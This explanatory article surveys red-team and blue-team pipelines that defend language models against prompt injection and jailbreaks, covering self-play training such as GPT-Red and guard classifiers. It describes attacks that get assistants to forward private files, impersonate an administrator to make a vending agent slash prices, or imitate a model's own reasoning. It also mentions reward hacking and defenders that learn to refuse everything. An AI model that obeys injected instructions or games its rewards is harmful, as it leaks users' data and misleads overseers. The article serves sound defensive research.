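# Red-team and blue-team pipelines for defending language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks

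## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the parts of a red-team and blue-team pipeline

A red-team and blue-team pipeline tests or protects a large language model by having other models attack and defend it. The names come from military and computer-security exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. In the pipeline, a red model writes prompt injections or jailbreaks against a target model, a blue model tries to stop them, and another model or ordinary code determines whether each attack succeeded. Developers run these pipelines before releasing a model to find its weaknesses and correct them through training. After release, a related set of guards and checks protects the model that the public uses.

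### Two attacks that people often confuse

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its developer has told it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker, and any harm falls on the public.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the user types the text, for instance to make a shop's customer-service bot ignore the shop's rules, and the shop bears the damage. In indirect injection, the text is in third-party content that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, shared document or email. The attacker is then an outsider, and the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, similarly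 separates attacks by whom they harm. Jailbreaks mostly involve content that is dangerous to the public, while injections harm particular people by leaking their data, altering their files or sending messages in their name.

Many writers say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) objected to this. Under his test, recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from the developer to untrusted text from someone else. The difference matters for defence because a model can learn to refuse a request for a weapon recipe whoever asks, while a request to forward a file looks like ordinary office work and may be wrong only because of who made it.

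Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read and send their mail to summarize the morning's messages, and one message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the user's private files to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it sends the files and the user sees an ordinary summary. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, raised this kind of case about a prototype phone assistant that Justin Alvey had built to search his mail and send replies he dictated. By default, nothing stopped such an assistant from acting on instructions inside a message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, added that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the malicious text on to the next inbox, as a computer worm does. In July 2026 Willison described a similar attack in Microsoft Word, in which Håkon Måløy got the Copilot assistant to copy hidden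 instructions from a source document into the new one it was drafting, which then spread them further. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix and still had none that covered the whole class of attack.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs built queries in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting in a visitor's input, so a visitor could enter a command where a name belonged. The fix was to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, noticed that applications built on language models paste strings together in the same way, and he hoped for the same fix, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the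 current architecture of language models.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees this as the root of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It says that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. An outside commentator quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) fully agreed with the agency.

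Developers of chat models wrap each piece of text in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool. They also train the model to rank these sources, so that it follows the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over a web page's. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the model itself as enforcing the ranking, so the ranking holds only as well as the model has learnt it.

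Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of models to see how well they distinguish roles. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect the tag. Because only the tag varied, the probes could not rely on differences in the text. They found that a text's style and its tag activate much the same internal features, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. A model therefore gives injected text the privileges of a role if the text sounds like that role. When they reworded attacks to remove the telltale style without changing the meaning to a human reader, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, according to Willison's summary of the work.

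Models learn to separate instructions from data to some degree, but an attacker can work against this tendency. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) treats separation as a matter of degree. It defines separation formally for models that answer a single prompt and offers a measure that needs only the model's outputs. Testers can use this measure to check whether better prompts or further training improve separation. Training can strengthen the tendency, but it cannot guarantee separation as a database does.

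### One round, step by step

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform where anyone's attacker can be tested against anyone's defender on a shared target. Its rounds clearly show the parts of a pipeline. Suppose the target is the mail assistant.

The red model receives a short description of the target model, along with any hints from earlier rounds, and writes an email intended to make the target model forward a private file. The blue model then reads the email and blocks it, allows it, or rewrites it to remove the suspicious part. The target model responds to whatever the blue model lets through. Some blue models can also filter that response before it is sent.

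The pipeline then decides whether the attack succeeded, using either a judge, which is a language model that reads the exchange and scores it, or a deterministic arbiter, which is fixed code that applies a test with a definite answer. For the mail assistant, the tester might plant a canary secret, a made-up string, in one of the private files and have the code search all outgoing mail for it. Shen and colleagues put fabricated account numbers and override codes in their target for this purpose. A real leak reproduces one of them exactly, whereas a model that invents a plausible account number has leaked nothing, and a judge without the list could easily confuse the two. If the two sides agreed on such a marker beforehand, a match decides the round and the platform doesn't consult the judge on the outcome.

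The pipeline uses the verdict in the next round. In ACEA, both sides receive it as written hints about what worked, and neither model's weights change. Other pipelines use the verdict as a training signal, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, an attacker that learns alongside the defenders it attacks.

When the blue model blocks an attack outright, the ACEA target still generates a reply, which only the scorer sees. The record therefore shows whether the blocked email was dangerous or weak. It also shows whether the guard or the target was responsible for a successful defence. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the target refused every attack unaided. The choice of target mattered more than anything else Shen and colleagues varied. With the same weak defence, attacks never succeeded against one target but succeeded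 against another in 70% of rounds. These are small experiments, mostly single runs, and repeating one pairing three times gave success rates of 20%, zero and 20%, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Before release and in use

The round above is a test. The attacker is a program and the mail account is simulated, so a leak does no harm, and the arbiter can wait until the round ends to look for the canary. Developers can run many such rounds and collect a list of failures, which they often use as training data. Training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them is called adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used a series of red models for adversarial training of every production model since GPT-5.2, and that it also uses them to measure progress.

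A pipeline in use has no red model. The attacks come from strangers, mixed in with far more harmless messages, and nobody knows in advance which is which. A guard model (a separate classifier or language model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked) has to label the stranger's email before the assistant acts on it, or fixed code has to decide whether a message may leave the outbox. The guard often has to predict what the assistant will do, while the testing judge can examine what it did. A missed attack loses the files and a false alarm blocks real mail, so a guard's false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks, matters about as much as the share of attacks it catches.

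Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has a run-time check of this sort called auto mode, which allows or blocks the assistant's proposed actions without asking the user each time. In August 2026 the company made it the default on most plans. Willison reports that the decision was based on a test in sessions with 1,053 paid testers, where a single permission request partway through was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. This is a strong case against relying on tired humans to approve commands. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, where the attacker tries to make the command look harmless, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation on that point.

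The two pipelines are easy to confuse because the same guard model can appear in both, and "blue" can refer to either the guard or a target model that is learning to protect itself. The distinction matters because a good score before release shows only how a system performed against attacks that its testers thought of or their red model found. It doesn't show how likely a particular user's assistant is to resist an attack after release.

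### Reading an attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Papers count it differently. Shen and colleagues count rounds:

ASR = (number of rounds in which the attacker achieved its declared objective) / (number of rounds)

Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt at it works, and they plot the success rate against the number of queries allowed. This rate can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% when p is 1% and k is 100. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula. Wallace and colleagues found that, for the same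 number of queries, a red model that refined its attack in sequence beat one that made separate attempts.

A low attack success rate needs the same care, because it covers only attacks like those tried. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and of one kind, the usual statistical rule of thumb would put the success rate of each below about 0.05%. Willison found the result surprising and encouraging but still advised against deploying any system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

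How much the attacker can see also matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, the attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the result. With scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. With outputs only, the attacker sees the final text or label. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant may see even less, perhaps only whether the files arrive, but could open an account with the same product and practise on it. During training, GPT-Red has more access than the stranger. It usually sees the user's latest message and the place where its text will go, can query the defender a limited number of times, and often gets probabilities as well. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has ample computing power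 at every level. They don't consider a defence meaningfully secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

Finally, the meaning of any rate depends on whether the attacker could respond to the defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written before the defence was tested. It is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether a defence stops known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence, tries an attack, and revises it. A guard trained to recognise last year's malicious emails can score perfectly on a static test of those emails, but that score is little evidence that it will catch new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

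### Origins and the points in dispute

The main ideas date from 2022 and early 2023. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model, the red model, write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier to find the offensive replies. It found 18,444, or 3.7%. When they trained the red model by rewarding it for success, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the same word because it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. The checker can also be ordinary code, and one of their examples is a short Python function that looks for social security numbers. In September 2022, Willison named prompt injection after Riley Goodside had posted examples of it. He already doubted that another AI model could detect such attacks, since the attacker's text can be aimed at the detector too. Greshake and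 colleagues then introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker takes no part in the conversation. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the person reading it, could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar.

This work has led to three views of how to build a defence. The first is that developers should train attacker and defender models against each other until the target can resist attacks by itself. The second is that guard models should screen the target's inputs and outputs. The third is that fixed code, rather than a model, should make the final decision on whether an action, such as sending a file, may go ahead. Supporters of these views disagree about who can be trusted to score an attack, whether guard models withstand attackers who adapt to them, and whether hardening a model against one set of attacks protects it from new ones.

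## The case for training attacker and defender models against each other

The simplest form of adversarial training uses a fixed collection of attacks, which developers gather from human red-teamers, models prompted to write attacks, and deployed products. Wallace and colleagues, who built OpenAI's GPT-Red, argue that such collections are too small. A model quickly overfits to them, learning to resist the patterns they contain while staying vulnerable to other attacks. The problem grows as assistants gain tools, since every tool that reads mail, files or web pages gives an attacker another place to put text.

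Their alternative is an attacker model that learns. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, that kind stops earning the attacker any reward, so training pushes the attacker towards another kind, which then becomes training data for the defender. The data gets harder as the defender improves, which a fixed collection cannot do. (Papers on this method usually call the red model the attacker and the target model the defender, because the target itself learns to resist.)

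*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this argument by training one side at a time. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did less well on others. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the original model, Qwen2.5-14B, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 37% after training against an attacker that was also learning. An attacker trained against a frozen defender came to use one tactic for 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned. The attacks from Perez and colleagues' red model had become less varied in the same way.

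### The contest as a minimax problem

Liu and colleagues write the contest as

min_A max_D E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from A and y drawn from D(x)

The attacker's policy A gives the probability that it writes each possible prompt x. The defender uses its policy D to choose a reply y to that prompt. A reward model r scores each exchange between −1 and 1. Training adjusts D to raise the average score E and A to lower it. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss.

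A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither side can improve on by changing its own policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0, which they count as safe. A plain refusal scores 0, so the defender can always average at least 0 by refusing. If some prompt drew replies that scored below 0, the attacker could bring the average below 0 by sending only that prompt, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

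*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) strengthened this result. The attacker moves first and the defender sees the attack before replying, so the paper requires the defender to give the best available reply to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. Every reply such a defender might give then scores at least 0, whereas the earlier proof covers only the average reply.

Both theorems describe where training would end if it worked perfectly. Liu and colleagues say an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and Wen and colleagues call it generally intractable for large language models and settle for an approximation. The theorems also define "safe" by the reward model's scores, so a harmful reply that the reward model misjudges still counts as safe. They are more useful as a reason to train both sides than as a guarantee of safety. A defender trained against a frozen attacker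 gets no training on prompts that attacker doesn't write.

### Why practical rewards are not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the attacker's task becomes too easy when its reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed. Such a reward suits a game like chess, but an assistant also has to help its user. The attacker can therefore win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. It then has little reason to look for attacks that would do real harm, and the defender gets little practice against them.

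GPT-Red's training usually gives the attacker and defender separate rewards. The attacker earns its reward for a valid attack that reaches its goal, and the defender earns its own for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. In the mail assistant example, suppose the attacker earns 1 point if a valid email gets the private file sent, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 1 for keeping the file private and delivering the summary the user asked for, 0 for keeping it private without delivering the summary, and -1 for sending it. The last column shows what the attacker would earn if its reward were the negative of the defender's.

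| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Attacker if zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant ignores the injected instruction and delivers the summary | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The assistant sends the private file | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The assistant refuses to do anything with the inbox | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker breaks the rules, for example by altering the user's own request, and the pipeline rejects the attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

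The attacker's and defender's points add up to 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, so one side's gain is not always the other's loss. A zero-sum attacker would score higher when the assistant refuses everything than when it does its job, so it would earn points for any email that merely stops the assistant from working. With separate rewards, the attacker earns points only for stealing the file. However, the defender then gets no practice against sabotage unless the developer makes sabotage one of the attacker's goals.

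A defender that refuses every request never leaks a file, so if the reward depended only on resisting attacks, refusing would be a perfect strategy and training would probably find it. Under the rewards in the table, refusing always earns 0, while summarising safely earns 1.

In training against jailbreaks, harmless requests take the place of the user's task. Liu and colleagues started from 26,000 requests, half of them harmless. Their attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, and it loses reward if a rewrite makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful. The defender loses reward for refusing a harmless request. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request, or when it declines a harmless one and steers the user elsewhere. Gibberish counts as neither complying nor declining.

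In one experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plainly worded harmful requests, with no attacker. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for their full method, which includes a learning attacker. But the defender's compliance with harmless requests that looked suspicious fell from 99% to 50%, while the full method kept it at 97%. In their results, training against a learning attacker made the defender safer while keeping it useful.

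### From alternating rounds to self-play

Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta built an early version of such a contest, described in *MART* (2023). The attacker and defender started as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with basic training in following instructions, and the team supplied about 1,700 hand-written attack prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on its last successes and the defender answered them. Two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe answers and the defender on the answers that were both safe and helpful.

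After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on held-out attack prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, as measured with the same reward model that had guided the training. Human raters found a smaller but still large drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Ge and colleagues also tried character strings that a program had computed to break a model. These drew the most unsafe answers in the first round but lost their effect after one round of safety training, which fits the argument that fixed attacks become outdated.

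MART also shows a problem for the theory, because it ran out of harder attacks. Once only about 10% of the attacker's prompts worked, the team had too few successes to train on and stopped. They suggested that further progress would need outside attacks, such as ones from human red-teamers. Later work therefore had to keep the attacker improving. Wallace and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Ma, Yang and colleagues, which studies red-team models that evolve through multi-round games, as one of the works closest to their own.

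Liu and colleagues dropped the separate rounds. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It generates a new attack each time and immediately uses the result to update the model. The attacker and defender each reason before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Attacks were less varied without this hidden reasoning.

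In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues also train both sides at the same time, but as two separate models. Their judge compares two replies and picks the better one, because language models are poor at scoring a single reply accurately. Wen and colleagues return to training the models in turns, freezing one while they train the other. They first train the attacker on worked examples of twenty ways to disguise a request, because an untrained attacker often refused to write attacks. During the training that followed, the attacker combined these disguises in ways the examples had not shown, such as using role-play together with translation.

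All four of these projects mainly train models to handle harmful requests, so they are evidence about jailbreaks more than about prompt injection.

### One model in both roles, or two

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, switching roles by instruction, so the developer has only one model to hold in memory and update. But the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues deal with this by normalising rewards separately for each role, which they found critical. Wen and colleagues consider the conflict inevitable and use separate models.

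Paulus and colleagues argue for separate attacker and defender models on safety grounds, since a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe as a defender. A shared model might also resolve the conflict between the two roles by refusing to write attacks at all. Using two models doesn't entirely prevent such refusals, because a separate attacker may have had safety training of its own. For their Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues had to use an attacker whose refusals had been removed.

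Both teams that trained separate attacker and defender models report better results than Self-RedTeam. In Paulus and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of disguised requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded 31.6% of the time against the original model, 16.8% against Self-RedTeam and 4.7% against AdvGame. Against PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a model keeps rewording a request in response to the defender, the corresponding rates were 45.0%, 37.2% and 7.2%. AdvGame had no advantage against computed strings of characters, which succeeded 25.3% of the time against it and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Its attacker writes only readable text, so its defender had not trained on such strings. On Llama, AdvGame also reduced the defender's compliance with harmless requests that looked suspicious from 98.8% to 69.9%.

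Separation cannot explain the whole improvement, because AdvGame also changed the rewards, the judge and the training algorithm. Paulus and colleagues tested a variant that kept the two models and the new rewards but used single scores and an algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full method. HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time, barely less often than against Self-RedTeam.

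The same team removed parts of the full method one at a time. When the attacker stopped learning to attack, the WildJailbreak rate rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Having the judge score each reply alone raised it to 30.8%. Generating training conversations with the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, raised it the most, to 49.5%. A learning attacker helped in these experiments, but less than the judge's scoring method and the averaging did.

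### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies self-play mainly to prompt injection and at a far larger scale. One attacker trains against a varied population of defenders. Each pass through the loop has seven steps, shown here with the mail assistant:

1. The pipeline picks a task, such as summarising the inbox, together with the files it needs and one of the defenders.
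2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of one email, and what the attack must achieve, such as getting a private file sent out. It tells the attacker the goal and a limited amount about the situation.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The pipeline discards the trial runs.
4. The pipeline checks that the attack and the task are legitimate, and gives a reward of 0 if the attack is invalid.
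5. It inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on from there.
6. It works out the rewards by checking whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Restricting where the attacker can place its attack keeps the exercise realistic. The attacker may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unimportant files. It may not change anything the user or developer controls, such as the user's file of standing instructions for a coding assistant. A stranger can send someone an email but can't rewrite their mail program, so an attacker allowed to do both in training would learn tricks that are useless outside the simulation.

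Models trained with reinforcement learning often find ways to earn reward without doing the task, so the pipeline also has to reject invalid attacks. Both ordinary code and language models check the attacks. These checks may require an attack to match the format of the tool response it replaces, or to stay under a certain length. If the attacker replaces an image in a document, the new image must keep the facts the user asked for, so that the task remains solvable. For jailbreaks, the pipeline rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. It also rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation. Wallace and colleagues inspected samples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

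The attacker practises with a tool that queries the defender. It writes an attack to a file and passes the file to the tool, which inserts the attack into the defender's input and runs the defender. The tool can return probabilities, the defender's full sequence of actions, and comments from judge models. The attacker can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that generates and combines many variants. In some environments, it can build up an attack over several turns of conversation. Human red-teamers work in a similar way. The developer can directly increase the compute used on each attack by allowing more queries.

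The tasks come mostly from OpenAI's ordinary training. The pipeline takes an existing exercise in web research, office work or coding, interrupts it when the defender reads outside material, and lets the attacker edit that material. As OpenAI adds exercises to teach its models new skills, it can turn them into attack environments too, so it doesn't have to build separate ones. The collection covers web pages, mail and calendar services, software functions of any kind, code repositories and screenshots. For direct injection, the developer gives the defender a rule that code can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker tries to make the defender break it by writing a message with less authority than the developer's.

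GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run on public record. They included ordinary exercises in the training so that GPT-Red would keep its general skills. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which is the company's most resistant model so far according to OpenAI's own tests.

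### What the attacker learned

In smaller runs to study the method, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker started with simple attacks, such as text meant to cancel earlier instructions. It later found more elaborate ones, including imitations of the defender's reasoning that the defender treats as its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same weakness in their work on how models confuse roles.

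An attacker that moves through strategies like this could forget the old ones. To check, the team tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender, including the early ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were strong mainly against that defender.

The number of defenders also mattered. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, no single strategy works on all of them, so the attacker does better by probing each one for its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight, and many failed. This supports their claim that the attacker had tailored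 its attacks, although the experiment used an early training run and defenders that could not learn in response.

Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, who had written indirect injections for a range of simulated assistants in a public competition in 2025. They removed the human attacks and had models write new ones for the same scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the defender, did about as well as the humans on average. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red, which also had the tool, did best. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 using the tool is the most informative, because it shows what the training added beyond the chance to practise. GPT-Red tended to make more queries, but it succeeded more often even with the same number.

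A second test supports the same conclusion. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios to extract private data, and each could use what it learned in one scenario in later ones. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

In a test outside simulation, GPT-Red attacked the AI agent running a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and places orders. GPT-Red's three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three by impersonating a trusted administrator. Unlike an ordinary customer, GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to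 practise on. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system, but it covered only one machine and three goals.

### Objections and the replies to them

The first difficulty is that these results come from OpenAI's own attacker and defenders, and mostly from its own tests. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by using scenarios from a public competition. They also say the comparison doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than humans in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never generates.

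Self-RedTeam shows why outside checks matter, because other teams reproduced its main finding but failed to reproduce one of its supporting findings. Liu and colleagues released their trained models, and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) and MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) both tested the Qwen2.5-7B version. On WildGuardTest, all three papers report a clear drop in attack success, from 30% to 18% in Self-RedTeam, from 39% to 22% in AdvGame and from 37% to 26% in MAGIC. On a set of human-written role-play jailbreaks, Self-RedTeam reports a fall from 39% to 22%, but the other two papers report almost no change, at about 36% and 32%. Both of those teams were promoting rival methods, and the released model may not be the exact version behind the published figures.

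A second objection is the cost of computing. Paulus and colleagues used 16 high-end graphics processors for up to two days to train models of seven or eight billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method's extra computing is a drawback. Liu and colleagues reply that self-play took only 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, and that the difference disappeared once they added the ordinary fine-tuning that both versions needed. That answers the objection for small models, but few developers could afford to train at GPT-Red's scale. Wallace and colleagues justify the expense as an investment, because each more robust model gives the next attacker a better opponent to learn from.

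As Shen and colleagues note, training an attacker and a defender against each other means updating the weights of both models, which excludes anyone who cannot access their model's weights. A shop that rents the model behind its customer-service bot, for example, depends on its supplier to do the training.

Training also produces a strong attacker, which someone could steal or misuse. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Liu and colleagues accept that others could use their attacks against less secure models, but argue that developers can't build robust defences without finding the weaknesses first, and they include a plan for safeguards. Paulus and colleagues advise keeping trained attackers and their prompts in controlled settings for authorised testing. These controls help protect the trained models, but they would only slow down a well-funded criminal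 group, which could get the necessary hardware and train its own attacker with the researchers' public code.

The last objection is that the attackers have been trained less on some kinds of attack than on others. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks through images, and that they plan to extend it. The smaller projects suggest that multi-turn attacks are a serious gap. Wen and colleagues tested their defender with an automated attacker that plans whole conversations, and counted a harmful request as successful if any of ten strategies worked. Training lowered the attacker's success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%. They describe this as a substantial improvement and a sign that what the defender learned carries over to longer conversations, but the attacker still succeeded with most requests.

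## The case for screening inputs and outputs with guard models

A business that rents its language model can't train it against an attacker that learns, but it can screen the model's inputs and outputs with a guard model. Because the guard works on text, it leaves the rented model's weights unchanged and can often protect the next model too. Developers can also retrain a small guard separately, possibly within days of a new attack, while hardening the model it protects means retraining and retesting that whole model.

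Guards are especially useful against serious but narrow harms. A target model has to handle many kinds of requests, and training it to resist attacks can make it refuse harmless ones, as happened with AdvGame's Llama model. A guard can be limited to one subject, such as chemical weapons, so most of its mistakes affect people who ask about that subject.

Supporters of guards usually present them as one layer among several. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. They replayed a sample of prompts from human red-teamers. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against the target alone, 2% with a guard on the input, and 0.5% with guards on both input and output. The 14% is low for an unguarded target, probably because the red-teamers had already changed their questions to get past a guard.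 If two layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, together they would miss 1%. In practice, a well-disguised attack may get past both, so a second guard helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's.

### How developers build a guard

Anthropic's guards begin with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists categories of allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language. The chemical weapons policy, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the list of allowed content essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

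The developer then turns the policy into training examples. Sharma and colleagues prompt a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write requests in every category and replies to them. They add translations, paraphrases and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks. A red model also writes new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. Contractors supply harmless text so that the guard also trains on plenty of ordinary use. When the policy changes, the developer can generate a new training set without waiting to collect real attacks.

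The developer then fine-tunes a language model on the examples. Sharma and colleagues compared fine-tuned guards with a simpler option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same task. The prompted guards stopped fewer jailbreaks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more to run. Performance generally improved with larger guards, more training data and more ways of rewriting the examples.

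Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks any text that the guard scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so a guard's detection rate means little without its false positive rate at the same threshold. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

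### Injection detectors, language-model guards and streaming classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier that screens incoming text for attacks. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an open-source toolkit for protecting AI agents that includes version 2 of the classifier. A small detector uses little enough compute to run on every email and web page that an assistant opens. Its weakness is that an injected instruction can be worded exactly like a legitimate one.

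LlamaFirewall therefore includes a second guard that reads the agent's written reasoning and checks whether it still serves the user's goal. If the mail assistant was asked for a summary but starts planning to forward files, this guard can detect the change even when the email looked harmless. The LlamaFirewall paper describes the method as experimental but reports that it generally prevents indirect injections better than earlier approaches. A third component scans the code that an agent writes for security flaws.

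Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model fine-tuned to label a user's request or the target model's reply as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2 and 3 are built on newer Llama models. Google's ShieldGemma has a similar design. These guards look for harmful content, so they are better suited to detecting jailbreaks than injections. They are also slower than small classifiers.

Both designs can label a finished piece of text, but chat products show a reply while the target is still writing it. A guard that waits for the end either delays the reply or acts after the user has read it. Anthropic's output classifier instead updates its score after every token and stops the reply when the score passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues train it to minimise

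L = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

The label y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete reply will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. L_next, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it keeps the classifier close to its original training. During training, the team gradually replaces p_t with the highest estimate so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop a reply.

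The software around a classifier needs testing too. During Anthropic's red-teaming, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report appeared to show a complete break of the system until the team found the cause.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed these guards to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of limited use.

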